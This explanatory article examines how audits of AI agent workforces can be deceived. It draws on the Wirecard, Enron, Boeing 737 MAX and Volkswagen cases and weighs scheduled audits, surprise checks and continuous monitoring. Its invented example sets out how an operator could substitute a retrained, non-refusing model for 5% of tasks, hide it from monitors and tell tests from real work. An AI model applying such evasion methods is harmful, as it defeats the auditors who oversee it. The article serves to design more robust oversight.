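# Scheduled audits, unannounced checks and continuous assurance when organizations deceive their inspectors

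## What can an audit confirm about an AI workforce?

In an audit, an independent party gathers evidence about a claim and gives an opinion on whether it is correct. Investors rely on audits of company accounts, and buyers rely on similar examinations of consumer products and food supply chains. Researchers and companies have begun to audit artificial intelligence, including AI workforces. An AI workforce is the group of AI agents an organization uses to do work that employees would otherwise do. Each agent is a program built around a language model, and can read files, send messages, enter records and run other software with little supervision. The operator is the organization that runs the agents and undergoes the audit.

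An auditor may want to know, for instance, whether the agents refuse to falsify records. The answer is useful to outsiders only if the auditor examined the same agents that do the work. An operator that wants to pass can prepare for the visit, supply false evidence, or show the auditor one system and run another.

### Claims, evidence and levels of assurance

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard for accountants from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), sets out the general procedure for examining anything other than past financial information. Accountants call these examinations assurance engagements, though writers on AI usually call them audits.

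An audit starts from a claim that someone has measured against stated criteria. For an AI workforce, the claim might be that every agent ran the approved configuration from March to August, and the criteria would list the exact files and settings that count as approved. The auditor then collects evidence, such as deployment logs and test results. Checking everything is rarely practical, so the auditor tests a sample and uses it to form an opinion on the whole.

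The confidence an auditor's opinion deserves depends on the type of engagement. Under "reasonable assurance", the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion that the claim is correct in all important respects. Under "limited assurance", the auditor accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the claim is materially wrong. In a limited engagement, the auditor may rely mostly on questions to staff and comparisons of aggregate figures, checking fewer items and perhaps not testing controls, which are the procedures an organization uses to make sure it follows its own rules. If a log of model versions had an odd gap, the auditor could accept an engineer's plausible explanation without investigating further. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor must do more than ask the people responsible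 for the relevant controls to establish that those controls are in place.

The IAASB holds that the level of assurance can't ordinarily be expressed as a percentage. It also holds that even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, partly because auditors test selectively and partly because most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

### An opinion on a date and an opinion on a period

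SOC 2 reports show how much the time covered by an auditor's opinion matters. They concern the controls of a company that handles data or runs processes for others, such as a cloud provider or a payroll firm. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) developed the framework, and Chris Halterman, who chaired one of its task forces, explained it in *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (Journal of Accountancy, 2011).

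In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion, as of one date, on whether management's description matches the actual system and whether the controls are suitably designed, meaning they would meet the criteria if they worked. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls did work, along with the accountant's tests and their results. That opinion covers operation "throughout the specified period", according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans hosted on the U.S. Department of Labor's website. *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports*, by the accounting firm Wolf & Company, says the period is commonly 12 months and can run from six to 18.

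Suppose an operator requires two people to approve any change to its AI models and enter it in a change log. A Type 1 report dated 1 March could confirm that the rule exists and would be adequate if people followed it. For a Type 2 report covering March to August, the accountant could sample log entries and check each for both approvals. Both opinions could be sound even if the operator had swapped a model in April without logging it, because the accountant sampled only recorded changes. To find the swap, the accountant would have to compare the log with an independent record of what the machines ran. Otherwise, the accountant must rely on management's claim that the log is complete. Halterman's article lists among management's duties a written representation that the information given to the auditor is complete.

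Management also decides which services the report covers, whether it is Type 1 or Type 2, and how long the period lasts. If a subcontractor supplies part of the service, management may choose to leave the subcontractor's controls outside the examination, which the comparison of SOC examinations calls the carve-out method. Many operators rent their models from an AI developer, so a carve-out could exclude the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI developers, argues that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's frontier model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

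The quality of auditors' work varies. In May 2026, the AICPA warned accountants who review other firms' work about SOC 2 engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients (*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, Journal of Accountancy, 2026). It said one engagement file is often not enough to reveal the problem, because reviewers have to compare several to see the repetition. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a whistleblower alleged that audit conclusions for clients of Delve, a compliance company, existed before the observation periods had ended, which Delve denies.

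"Attestation" means different things in accounting and computing. In an accountant's attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually management, measures the subject against the criteria, and the auditor gives an opinion on the result. People also use the word for a manager's signed statement, as when Brundage and colleagues list "attestations about training processes" among the materials a company would hand over in a basic audit. In computing, hardware attestation is a signed statement from a processor about the software loaded on it, which an outsider can verify. A manager's attestation is as reliable as the manager, while the reliability of hardware attestation depends on the security of the chip and on the party that vouches for the chip's signing key.

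### The parts of an approved configuration

The approved configuration is everything shaping the agents' behavior that the auditor examined and accepted. A language model is only one part of it. The AI workforce in use is the one the auditor approved only if all of the following match.

| Part | What it is | How an operator could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine the model's responses | Load a different file under the same model name |
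| Fine-tuned additions | Small sets of extra weights (adapters) that modify a base model | Attach or remove an adapter, in some systems for a single request |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that the model receives ahead of each task | Edit a text file |
| Safety filters | Separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs | Relax a threshold or install another filter |
| Tool permissions | The programs, files and accounts that an agent can use | Grant an account new rights |
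| Routing | Rules that determine which model receives which task | Add an exception for some tasks, users or hours |

Each of these changes takes minutes at most. Retraining a model takes longer, but the operator can do that beforehand on other machines and then switch models by loading a file. Switching back is just as quick.

A person outside the company would see little of this. The agents keep their names, since the operator's own software can supply the model name attached to an answer. A retrained copy of a model may also answer most ordinary requests much as the original does and differ only on those the retraining targeted. Inside the company there may well be traces, such as file dates, deployment logs and records of computer use, but the operator holds most of them and can edit them or switch the logging off. Records at an outside cloud provider are harder for the operator to alter,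 but they may show only that a machine was running, not which model was on it.

Checking each part separately is also not enough. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model which refuses harmful requests in an isolated chat may still contribute to harm inside an agent system that chains many tool calls together. Conversely, strong controls can keep risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. An auditor's approval therefore applies to a particular combination of model, tools and controls, and a change to the tool permissions can invalidate a finding about refusals even if the weights stay the same.

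### An invented example

This section and later ones use the example of an invented firm that runs 1,000 AI agents to keep its maintenance, safety and billing records. An auditor tested the agents, found that they refused every instruction to falsify a record, and approved their configuration. The firm then retrained a copy of the model so that it no longer refuses such instructions. The retrained copy now does 5% of the work, and the approved configuration does the rest.

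Substitution means running a different model or configuration from the approved one. It is called dilution when it affects only a fraction of the work, as it does here.

A manager who wants to backdate a safety inspection or hide a loss needs somebody to make the false entry. An agent that refuses to do this, or to carry out an illegal order, is in the way. But the approval is also worth money, because customers and regulators may insist on it. Brundage and colleagues expect audit credentials to help companies win contracts, particularly from governments and in regulated industries. The firm therefore does best by keeping the approval that the refusing agents earned and giving the jobs they would refuse to agents that will do them. It has no reason to replace the whole workforce, because most record-keeping involves no falsification, and a smaller share of replaced agents is harder to find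 by sampling. The example assumes this motive and does not estimate how many firms have it.

The firm could reach its 5% by running 50 of the 1,000 agents entirely on the retrained copy. An inspector who happened to open one of those 50 would then find the wrong model loaded. Or the firm could leave all 1,000 agents looking alike and have the router send one task in twenty to the retrained copy. Each agent's settings would then look correct, and the evidence would be in the routing rules. Either way, the firm would pick the tasks deliberately, so the 5% would probably include most of the records that an outsider has reason to worry about.

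A check's coverage, the share of the firm's real AI work it can reach, also matters. If the retrained copy works in a department that management left out of the audit's scope, the auditor can test everything within scope and accurately report finding nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues describe a related error called portfolio blindness, in which an auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and readers take the result as representative of the whole company.

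An auditor who found the 5% could not dismiss it just because it was small. Under the IAASB standard, a misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's users. The factors to weigh include whether the misstatement was intentional and whether it affects compliance with the law.

### Drift and deception

The running configuration can differ from the approved one without any dishonesty. An engineer may relax a filter because customers complained that it blocked harmless requests, and nobody may think to tell the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that it can make an audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose publishing each finding with the assumptions behind it and withdrawing the finding automatically once an assumption fails. This can work well with an honest operator, whose records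 will show that the filter changed, but an operator that conceals a substitution will also conceal the event that should have cancelled the approval.

Drift and deception also differ in timing. A filter that somebody relaxed in April and forgot is still relaxed when the auditor arrives in June, and a competent test may find it. A deceptive operator restores the filter the day before the visit and relaxes it again afterwards.

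Auditing standards recognize intentional misstatement, but ordinary procedures still rely heavily on the audited organization's cooperation. The IAASB requires auditors to keep a questioning attitude and to do further work when evidence conflicts. It also requires them to ask the organization whether it knows of any intentional misstatement, and allows them to accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. A careful deceiver will deny knowing of any misstatement and make sure the documents are consistent. Brundage and colleagues accept that less intensive AI audits may catch errors but are less likely to catch fraud. They propose four AI Assurance Levels as a scale of confidence in AI audits, and only the top two address deliberate deception.

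Senior management can sign a false statement in good faith. A department head might have switched models without telling the board, or an intruder might have tampered with the deployed software. An auditor who judged the claim by the signers' sincerity would then be misled.

### Three forms of checking

A scheduled, or point-in-time, audit supports a conclusion about one date or a short visit, usually on dates the auditor and the operator have agreed. It gives the auditor time to test agents in depth, interview staff and study how the parts of the system interact. It can reveal bad design and any drift still present on the day. But the auditor has to trust that the system on display is the one in daily use. The IAASB cautions that, even in ordinary engagements, discussing the timing and detail of procedures with the organization can make them too predictable to be effective.

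In an unannounced check, the operator does not know the time or the target beforehand. The invented firm could restore the approved configuration only if it could do so in the minutes between the inspector's arrival and the first test. An unannounced check still covers only the agents and tasks the inspector selects. It also depends on the operator being unable to tell tests from real work. Otherwise, a router could send all of the inspector's requests to the approved model.

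In continuous assurance, software collects evidence automatically and without planned gaps, and an independent party reviews it. A Type 2 report is not continuous assurance, because the accountant usually samples from the period and writes the opinion after it ends. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic deep assessments of slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and constant automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest, including configurations. Continuous collection addresses the timing problem because it leaves no unmonitored week in which to run the other model. The auditor still has to trust that the records are authentic and that they come from every machine doing the work. Hardware attestation could provide better evidence of authenticity, but if the invented firm ran its retrained copy on a server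 it had never connected to the monitoring system, the auditor would receive no records from that server.

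## How did Wirecard, Enron and Boeing mislead those who checked them?

Like the auditor of the invented firm, the auditors of Wirecard and Enron worked mostly from records that the companies themselves kept, and they approved false accounts for years. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020, and Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. Wirecard's auditors received forged documents, while Enron's saw real transactions that managers had arranged to make the accounts look better. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, similarly relied on Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX airliner, and two of the planes crashed. Part of the FAA worked from an outdated description of the 737 MAX.

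### Wirecard's trustee accounts

Wirecard handled card payments for online merchants. In countries where it had no licence, it claimed to work through partner companies that processed the payments and owed it a commission. It called this business third-party acquiring and booked most of it through three partners in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026).

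The commission never reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. Wirecard told its auditors that a trustee held the money in escrow accounts in Asia as security against refunds to shoppers. By June 2020 these balances supposedly came to €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the assets on Wirecard's balance sheet.

To confirm a bank balance, an auditor normally writes to the bank, which replies directly to the auditor. The trustee complicated this because he, not Wirecard, would have been the bank's customer. EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms, accepted confirmations from the trustee and documents that Wirecard passed on. The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that for more than three years EY had not asked the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money to confirm the balance directly. Throughout this time, EY gave Wirecard unqualified opinions (opinions without reservations).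 It first refused one in the summer of 2020, for the 2019 accounts, as dpa-AFX reported in *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026).

In October 2019, the Financial Times published internal documents suggesting that much of Wirecard's third-party business did not exist. Wirecard hired KPMG, another of the Big Four accounting firms, to investigate. Six months later, KPMG said in its *Report on the independent special investigation* (2020) that it could not establish whether the third-party revenue for 2016 to 2018 was real or invented.

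KPMG had trouble getting evidence from anyone outside Wirecard's circle of partners. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) lists contracts, invoices, statements of account, annual financial statements, and balance confirmations from the partners and trustees among the material the company made available, but no confirmation from a bank. Schirp & Partner, a law firm acting for investors, quotes KPMG as writing that it never received confirmations or account statements from the bank managing the trust accounts. Geoffrey Smith, writing for Investing.com, also quoted KPMG's complaint that management had not supplied the "declaration of completeness" KPMG had asked for.

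Even so, on the morning it received the report, Wirecard (2020) announced to the stock market that the investigation had identified no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. This was misleading because an investigator who can't see the bank's records will find neither the money nor proof of a forgery. Wirecard presented the lack of proof as if it cleared the company.

Asking Wirecard for more documents did not solve the problem, because people inside the company could forge them. KPMG wanted to see the authorization for a €50 million payment that Wirecard had received in 2018, supposedly from one of the escrow accounts. According to The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022), the company's former head of accounting admitted forging documents connected with that payment. Police found evidence that he did so in early 2020, during KPMG's investigation.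 The documents went to both KPMG and EY. He denied any part in the wider fraud.

Before it would approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts, EY asked the company to have €440 million moved from the trustee accounts to an account in Germany, which could not be faked with a forged letter. The money did not arrive. By then Wirecard had a new trustee, a lawyer in Manila, and claimed that the money was in two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. Both banks said in June 2020 that Wirecard was not a customer and that the documents bearing their names were false. The Philippine central bank said that none of the money had entered the country's financial system.

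Wirecard conceded on 18 June that the €1.9 billion was missing from the escrow accounts, and it was insolvent a week later. Every financial record of those accounts was forged, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*. The European Securities and Markets Authority also gives the figure of €1.9 billion in its *Fast track peer review report* on how German regulators supervised the company. Some later press reports put the missing sum at €1.7 billion.

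The criminal trial in Munich began in December 2022. Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, maintains that the third-party business was real and that other people diverted its income without his knowledge. In September 2026 the presiding judge said he had seen no indication that the business existed. The court has no doubt that the accounts were false, and the remaining dispute is over who was responsible. At the start of December 2026 the judges planned to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, although the date could slip, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*.

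APAS, the German body that oversees auditors, fined EY €500,000 in 2023 for breaches of professional duty in its audits of Wirecard from 2016 to 2018. It also barred the firm for two years from taking on new audit clients "of public interest", a category that includes listed companies (The Independent, *EY fined over audits of failed German payments firm Wirecard*). Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. People familiar with the ruling told The Irish Times that APAS left open whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently (*German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work*, 2023). EY regretted not discovering what it called a "collusive fraud".

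The bar on new clients ran until March 2026, according to GEA's *EY wächst trotz Wirecard-Sanktionen leicht* (2026). The civil cases continue. heise online's *Wirecard scandal* reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice ordered EY in December 2025 to open its Wirecard files to the insolvency administrator. In October 2026 the same court excluded shareholders' claims against EY from a collective test case. Shareholders can still sue EY separately, but they would have to show that it breached its duties as an auditor.

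### Enron's partnerships

Enron traded gas and electricity and held stakes in many other companies. Lenders and shareholders judged it by its profit and debt. Its managers improved both figures by moving loans and poor investments into partnerships that supposedly belonged to other people. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), a committee of three Enron directors, reconstructed the main deals in their *Report of Investigation*.

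The accounting rules of the time let a company leave such a partnership out of its own accounts if an independent investor controlled it and outside investors contributed equity worth at least 3% of its assets, which they had to be at risk of losing. For a partnership with $400 million in assets, the outsiders' stake had to be at least $12 million.

A partnership called Chewco failed this test. Enron managers set it up in 1997 to buy out the other investor in a joint venture. Much of the supposed outside equity was a loan from Barclays, a British bank, secured by $6.6 million in cash from the joint venture. Barclays could not lose the secured $6.6 million, so that amount did not count towards the 3%. The debts of Chewco and the joint venture therefore belonged in Enron's accounts from the start. Enron corrected the mistake only in November 2001, which added $711 million to the debt it had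 reported for 1997.

Other deals depended on reporting dates. Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that bought assets from Enron. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold them interests in seven assets, then bought back five after the reporting periods had closed. Powers and colleagues found that the partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset appeared to have lost value in the meantime. A buyer who is certain of getting its money back with a profit has in effect made a loan, but Enron's accounts showed the deals as sales, so it could report gains and less debt.

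Enron also tried to protect its profits from falling investments with a group of entities called the Raptors. In an ordinary hedge, another party agrees to cover the loss with its own money. The Raptors depended largely on Enron's own shares, so they could no longer pay when the investments and the shares fell together. They still kept almost $1 billion of losses out of Enron's reported profits between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

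These Enron contracts were signed, money changed hands, and lawyers and accountants reviewed much of the work. The deception was in the purpose of the deals and the terms that made them safe for the buyers. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes the committee's judgment that many of the most significant transactions "apparently were designed to achieve favorable financial statement results" rather than to transfer risk. According to the committee, Fastow made $30 million from the partnerships.

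It is less clear how far Enron misled its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. If so, Andersen applied the 3% test without seeing the agreement about the security. An auditor who saw only Enron's documents could not easily have noticed that the agreement was missing, but Barclays also had it.

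Andersen knew much more about the LJM deals and the Raptors. Powers and colleagues found that it had helped to structure the Raptors and had charged $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its normal audit fees. An internal e-mail from February 2001 suggests that Andersen was concerned about how Enron disclosed the partnerships. A week later, an Andersen partner told the board's audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures for adequacy and would sign off on the accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*.

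Andersen dismissed the committee's findings as self-serving because Enron's board had picked the committee's members. The objection has some force, since the board had approved Fastow's role in the partnerships. But the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which did not answer to Enron, reached similar conclusions about Andersen after reviewing more than 350 boxes of documents. It also blamed the board. The documents included notes for a board committee meeting in February 1999, in which Andersen's lead partner wrote that many of Enron's accounting practices pushed limits. Andersen had a strong reason to keep Enron as a client, having earned $52 million from it in 2000, about half for non-audit work.

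No routine audit exposed the partnerships. Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, warned its chairman about them in August 2001. By then, the fall in Enron's share price had made it impossible to keep the Raptors going. In October the company announced large losses on the deals and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Reporters and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, began asking questions. Enron corrected several years of accounts in November and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

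Former employees told reporters in 2002 that Enron had also fitted out a trading floor for a 1998 visit by stock analysts, who had come to judge the company's prospects. Staff, including secretaries, pretended to be making deals. The episode is a clear case of preparing for a scheduled visit. People sometimes cite it as a way Enron deceived its auditors, but it played no known part in Andersen's audits.

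### Boeing's description of the 737 MAX

Boeing promoted the 737 MAX to airlines as a plane that pilots of the previous 737 could fly with little extra training. A requirement for simulator sessions would have made the plane less attractive, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if the FAA imposed one. The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

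Boeing employees did much of the work of certifying the plane. The FAA does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so the law allows it to authorize a manufacturer's employees to check compliance on its behalf. Boeing pays and manages its authorized employees. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure on their work. The committee found several cases in which authorized employees knew of a problem and the FAA did not. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the committee considered this arrangement a conflict of interest.

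The most serious problem concerned software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

In the early design, MCAS operated only in fast, steep maneuvers that airline pilots rarely perform. It could move the tail surface by up to 0.6 degrees, and only when readings from two kinds of sensor agreed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to the low speeds at which planes fly just after take-off. The new version could move the surface by 2.5 degrees each time it activated, and a wrong reading from a single sensor could set it off. Boeing's early safety assessment had examined the weaker version. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries,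 concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function; information about it had reached separate groups in fragments.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will react within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing concealed this test from the FAA.

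The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training pilots would need. In early 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the group to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The group agreed, believing that MCAS would operate only in conditions far outside normal flight. That November, the pilot discovered in a simulator that the software now operated at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators. He did not correct the group's belief, and its final training report in 2017 did not mention MCAS.

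In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that it had told the FAA staff responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, but not the group that set the training, about the wider use of MCAS. An outsider who asked whether the FAA knew would therefore have got different answers from the two groups.

The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a criminal penalty. In 2022, a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud.

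In May 2024, the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024. The department made a new agreement in 2025 that let the company avoid prosecution, and the judge dismissed the case that November, although he criticized the outcome.

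Two crashes revealed the danger of MCAS, which the paperwork had not shown. A Lion Air plane crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines plane in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Levin (2020) reported in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the House investigators blamed errors in government oversight as well as Boeing's deception and engineering.

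The planes that Boeing delivered to airlines contained the software it had put through certification, so an inspector who compared them with the approved design would have found that they matched. But the description that one group of officials used was out of date. This is closer to the configuration drift described by Brundage and colleagues than to the substitution of Volkswagen's diesel cars or PIP's breast implants, where inspectors examined one thing and customers got another. Unlike in their description of drift, however, a person who knew about the discrepancy stayed silent.

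### Surprise visits and independent evidence

Inspectors who visited Wirecard's headquarters unannounced would have found working offices, real customers in Europe, and files containing the same forged confirmations that EY had already accepted. Financial Times reporters learned more in early 2019 by going to the addresses of some of Wirecard's partners in the Philippines, where they found a bus company at one and a retired seaman's home at another. These findings gave good reason to doubt the partners, but they could not show whether a bank account in Singapore was empty.

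Only the bank could answer that question. ISA 505, the IAASB's standard on external confirmations, requires the auditor to control the requests by choosing whom to ask, sending the letters and arranging for replies to come directly back. More generally, evidence should reach the auditor without passing through the audited firm, which could otherwise replace it.

A direct reply can still be false if the firm supplied the contact. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an employee whose signature appeared on one of the Wirecard documents. If an auditor had phoned that employee on a number from the trustee, the auditor might have heard a convincing confirmation from someone who really worked at the bank. It would have been safer to find the bank's head office independently and ask there.

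Another advantage of the €440 million transfer was that whoever controlled the accounts would have needed actual money to complete it. Even a successful transfer would have left some doubt, because a company can borrow money for a few days, so the auditor would have needed to check where the €440 million came from and whether it stayed in Germany.

More time on site would probably have made little difference at Enron, where Andersen already had staff working all year in a permanent office at the Houston headquarters. A confirmation from LJM2 would not have helped much either, because the partnership could have truthfully confirmed that it had bought the assets and paid for them.

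If Andersen had tracked the seven assets over the following months, it would have seen Enron buy back five of them and could have asked whether the original sales were real. For Chewco, Andersen lacked the agreement on the security for Barclays's loan and could have asked the bank for its copy. But better evidence helps only if the auditor acts on it. Andersen approved the accounts despite its doubts about the partnerships, so part of the remedy was an auditor with less to lose from refusing to approve them.

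Visiting Boeing's factories would have been the wrong check for MCAS, but it is a good way to catch production errors. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the panel during assembly and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it in place. Boeing could find no record of the removal, so an inspector reading the paperwork would have seen nothing wrong, but one standing beside the plane might have noticed the empty bolt holes.

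The FAA responded by limiting production of the MAX and sending more inspectors into the factories of Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage. Michael Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee in June 2024 that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on paperwork audits and too little on inspections. The FAA has since relaxed some of its controls. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing's employees to resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new planes, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

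To learn about the 2016 change to MCAS, the Aircraft Evaluation Group needed to get Boeing's design changes and simulator results directly, rather than through one pilot. More inspectors in the factory would not have revealed the change to the group. The group also needed a rule that a change to the software reopened any decision that depended on the old version. Even with that rule, somebody independent would still have had to detect the change, because the person who knew about it had a reason not to report it.

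The invented firm could copy Enron's timing by restoring the approved configuration for the last week of each quarter and handing over accurate logs for only those weeks. The auditor would then have to insist on logs for the weeks between. Alternatively, the firm could give the agents wider permissions and leave the old description in the audit file. A surprise visit could catch the wider permissions if the inspector read them from the running system instead of asking the firm for a printout.

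## How can inspectors be shown one system while another is in use?

The German carmaker Volkswagen and the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), unlike Boeing, could each show inspectors a version of their product that met the rules while customers used another.

To show inspectors one system while using another, an operator normally has to detect that a check is under way, switch to the approved version in time, and keep the other version out of the inspector's scope. An operator that always runs the other version where no inspector goes needs to do only the last of these.

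### Volkswagen's test mode

American regulators approve a new diesel car partly on the results of laboratory tests. The car stands on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets its wheels turn on the spot, while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds. According to *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014), the schedule for city driving takes 31 minutes and covers 11 miles, with 23 stops. A fixed schedule makes the results of different cars comparable, but manufacturers also know the exact pattern of the test in advance.

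Volkswagen began using that knowledge in 2006, when it was developing a diesel engine for the American market. It admitted the details in a statement of facts agreed with the Department of Justice as part of its January 2017 guilty plea. Supervisors had realized that they could not build an engine that would meet the new limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful air pollutants, and still attract enough buyers. Engineers wrote software that checked whether the car was following one of the published schedules. The software ran the car in a mode that met the limit during tests but cut back the emission controls on the road, where NOx sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

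Some of the engineers objected. At a meeting in November 2006, a supervisor in charge of engine development told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated in a similar way with a larger engine. Its cars injected a urea solution into the exhaust to remove NOx, but the software reduced the dose outside tests. Using less urea let Audi fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the trunk, and let drivers go further between services.

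Manufacturers had to describe and justify any feature that changed how the emission controls worked during driving. Volkswagen left the software out of its applications. To find it, regulators would have had to examine the code or drive the car in a way that the software did not treat as a test.

Checks on cars already in use covered cars with at least 50,000 miles behind them, but Thompson and colleagues note that these checks also took place on a dynamometer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen cars a year itself and picked some of them at random. Random selection did not help, because every affected car carried the software, so Volkswagen did not need to know which car the EPA had picked.

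In 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that a car would start in road mode and switch only when it detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, which does not happen on a dynamometer. Volkswagen installed the new software during routine maintenance of cars it had already sold, and told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement. Tests done at the time of approval could not have covered this software because it was installed years later.

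### The road tests of 2014

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions on American roads. European researchers had already found diesel cars exceeding NOx limits by four to seven times on certain routes. The American project was small, with about $69,000 in funding, according to slides from West Virginia University (2019). The original report called the cars A, B and C, but the slides name them.

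Thompson and colleagues connected portable instruments to the exhausts of the three cars and drove them on five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometer.

| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
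|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, a little over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain route | Not part of the laboratory tests |

The researchers had ruled out several innocent explanations for the gap. None of the cars showed a fault code. The engines were warm during the road tests, so they should have produced less NOx than in the part of the laboratory test that begins with a cold engine. The team had also compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's own.

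The choice of road made a large difference to the results. On a trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the limit, but it met the standard on flat stretches with cruise control. The car might have passed a short test on a level highway.

The measurements did not prove that Volkswagen was cheating. Thompson and colleagues said their conclusions applied only to those three cars, and even the BMW had done badly in the mountains. Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty. Its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate, and for more than a year they offered regulators other explanations and supposed fixes. The regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to a second engine calibration "intended to run only during certification testing", according to DieselNet's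 *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

About 590,000 cars in the United States had the software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. A week after publicly accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for such software and warned manufacturers that it might require tests beyond the usual ones.

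Before the Volkswagen scandal, the European Commission had set up a working group on the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Thompson and colleagues describe the two options the group considered most promising: a laboratory test with a randomly generated speed schedule and a road test with portable instruments. A random schedule would have prevented Volkswagen's software from recognizing the test by its published speed pattern, but the software could still have recognized it because the steering wheel stays straight on the rollers.

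The EU has required new models to pass a road test since September 2017, and all new cars since September 2019. The test lasts 90 to 120 minutes and covers city, country and motorway driving. The EU initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road and later reduced the allowance.

Many cars approved before then had high emissions. ICCT's *Reassessment of Excess NOx* examined about 1,400 tests by government authorities under controlled conditions. NOx exceeded a threshold that the ICCT considers suspicious in 85% of the tests on Euro 5 cars and in 77% of those on cars approved under the newer Euro 6 standard before the road test applied. The ICCT argues that the most extreme results almost certainly indicate a prohibited device, but it infers this from exhaust measurements. Proving it would require examining each car's software and deciding whether the law allowed what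 the software did.

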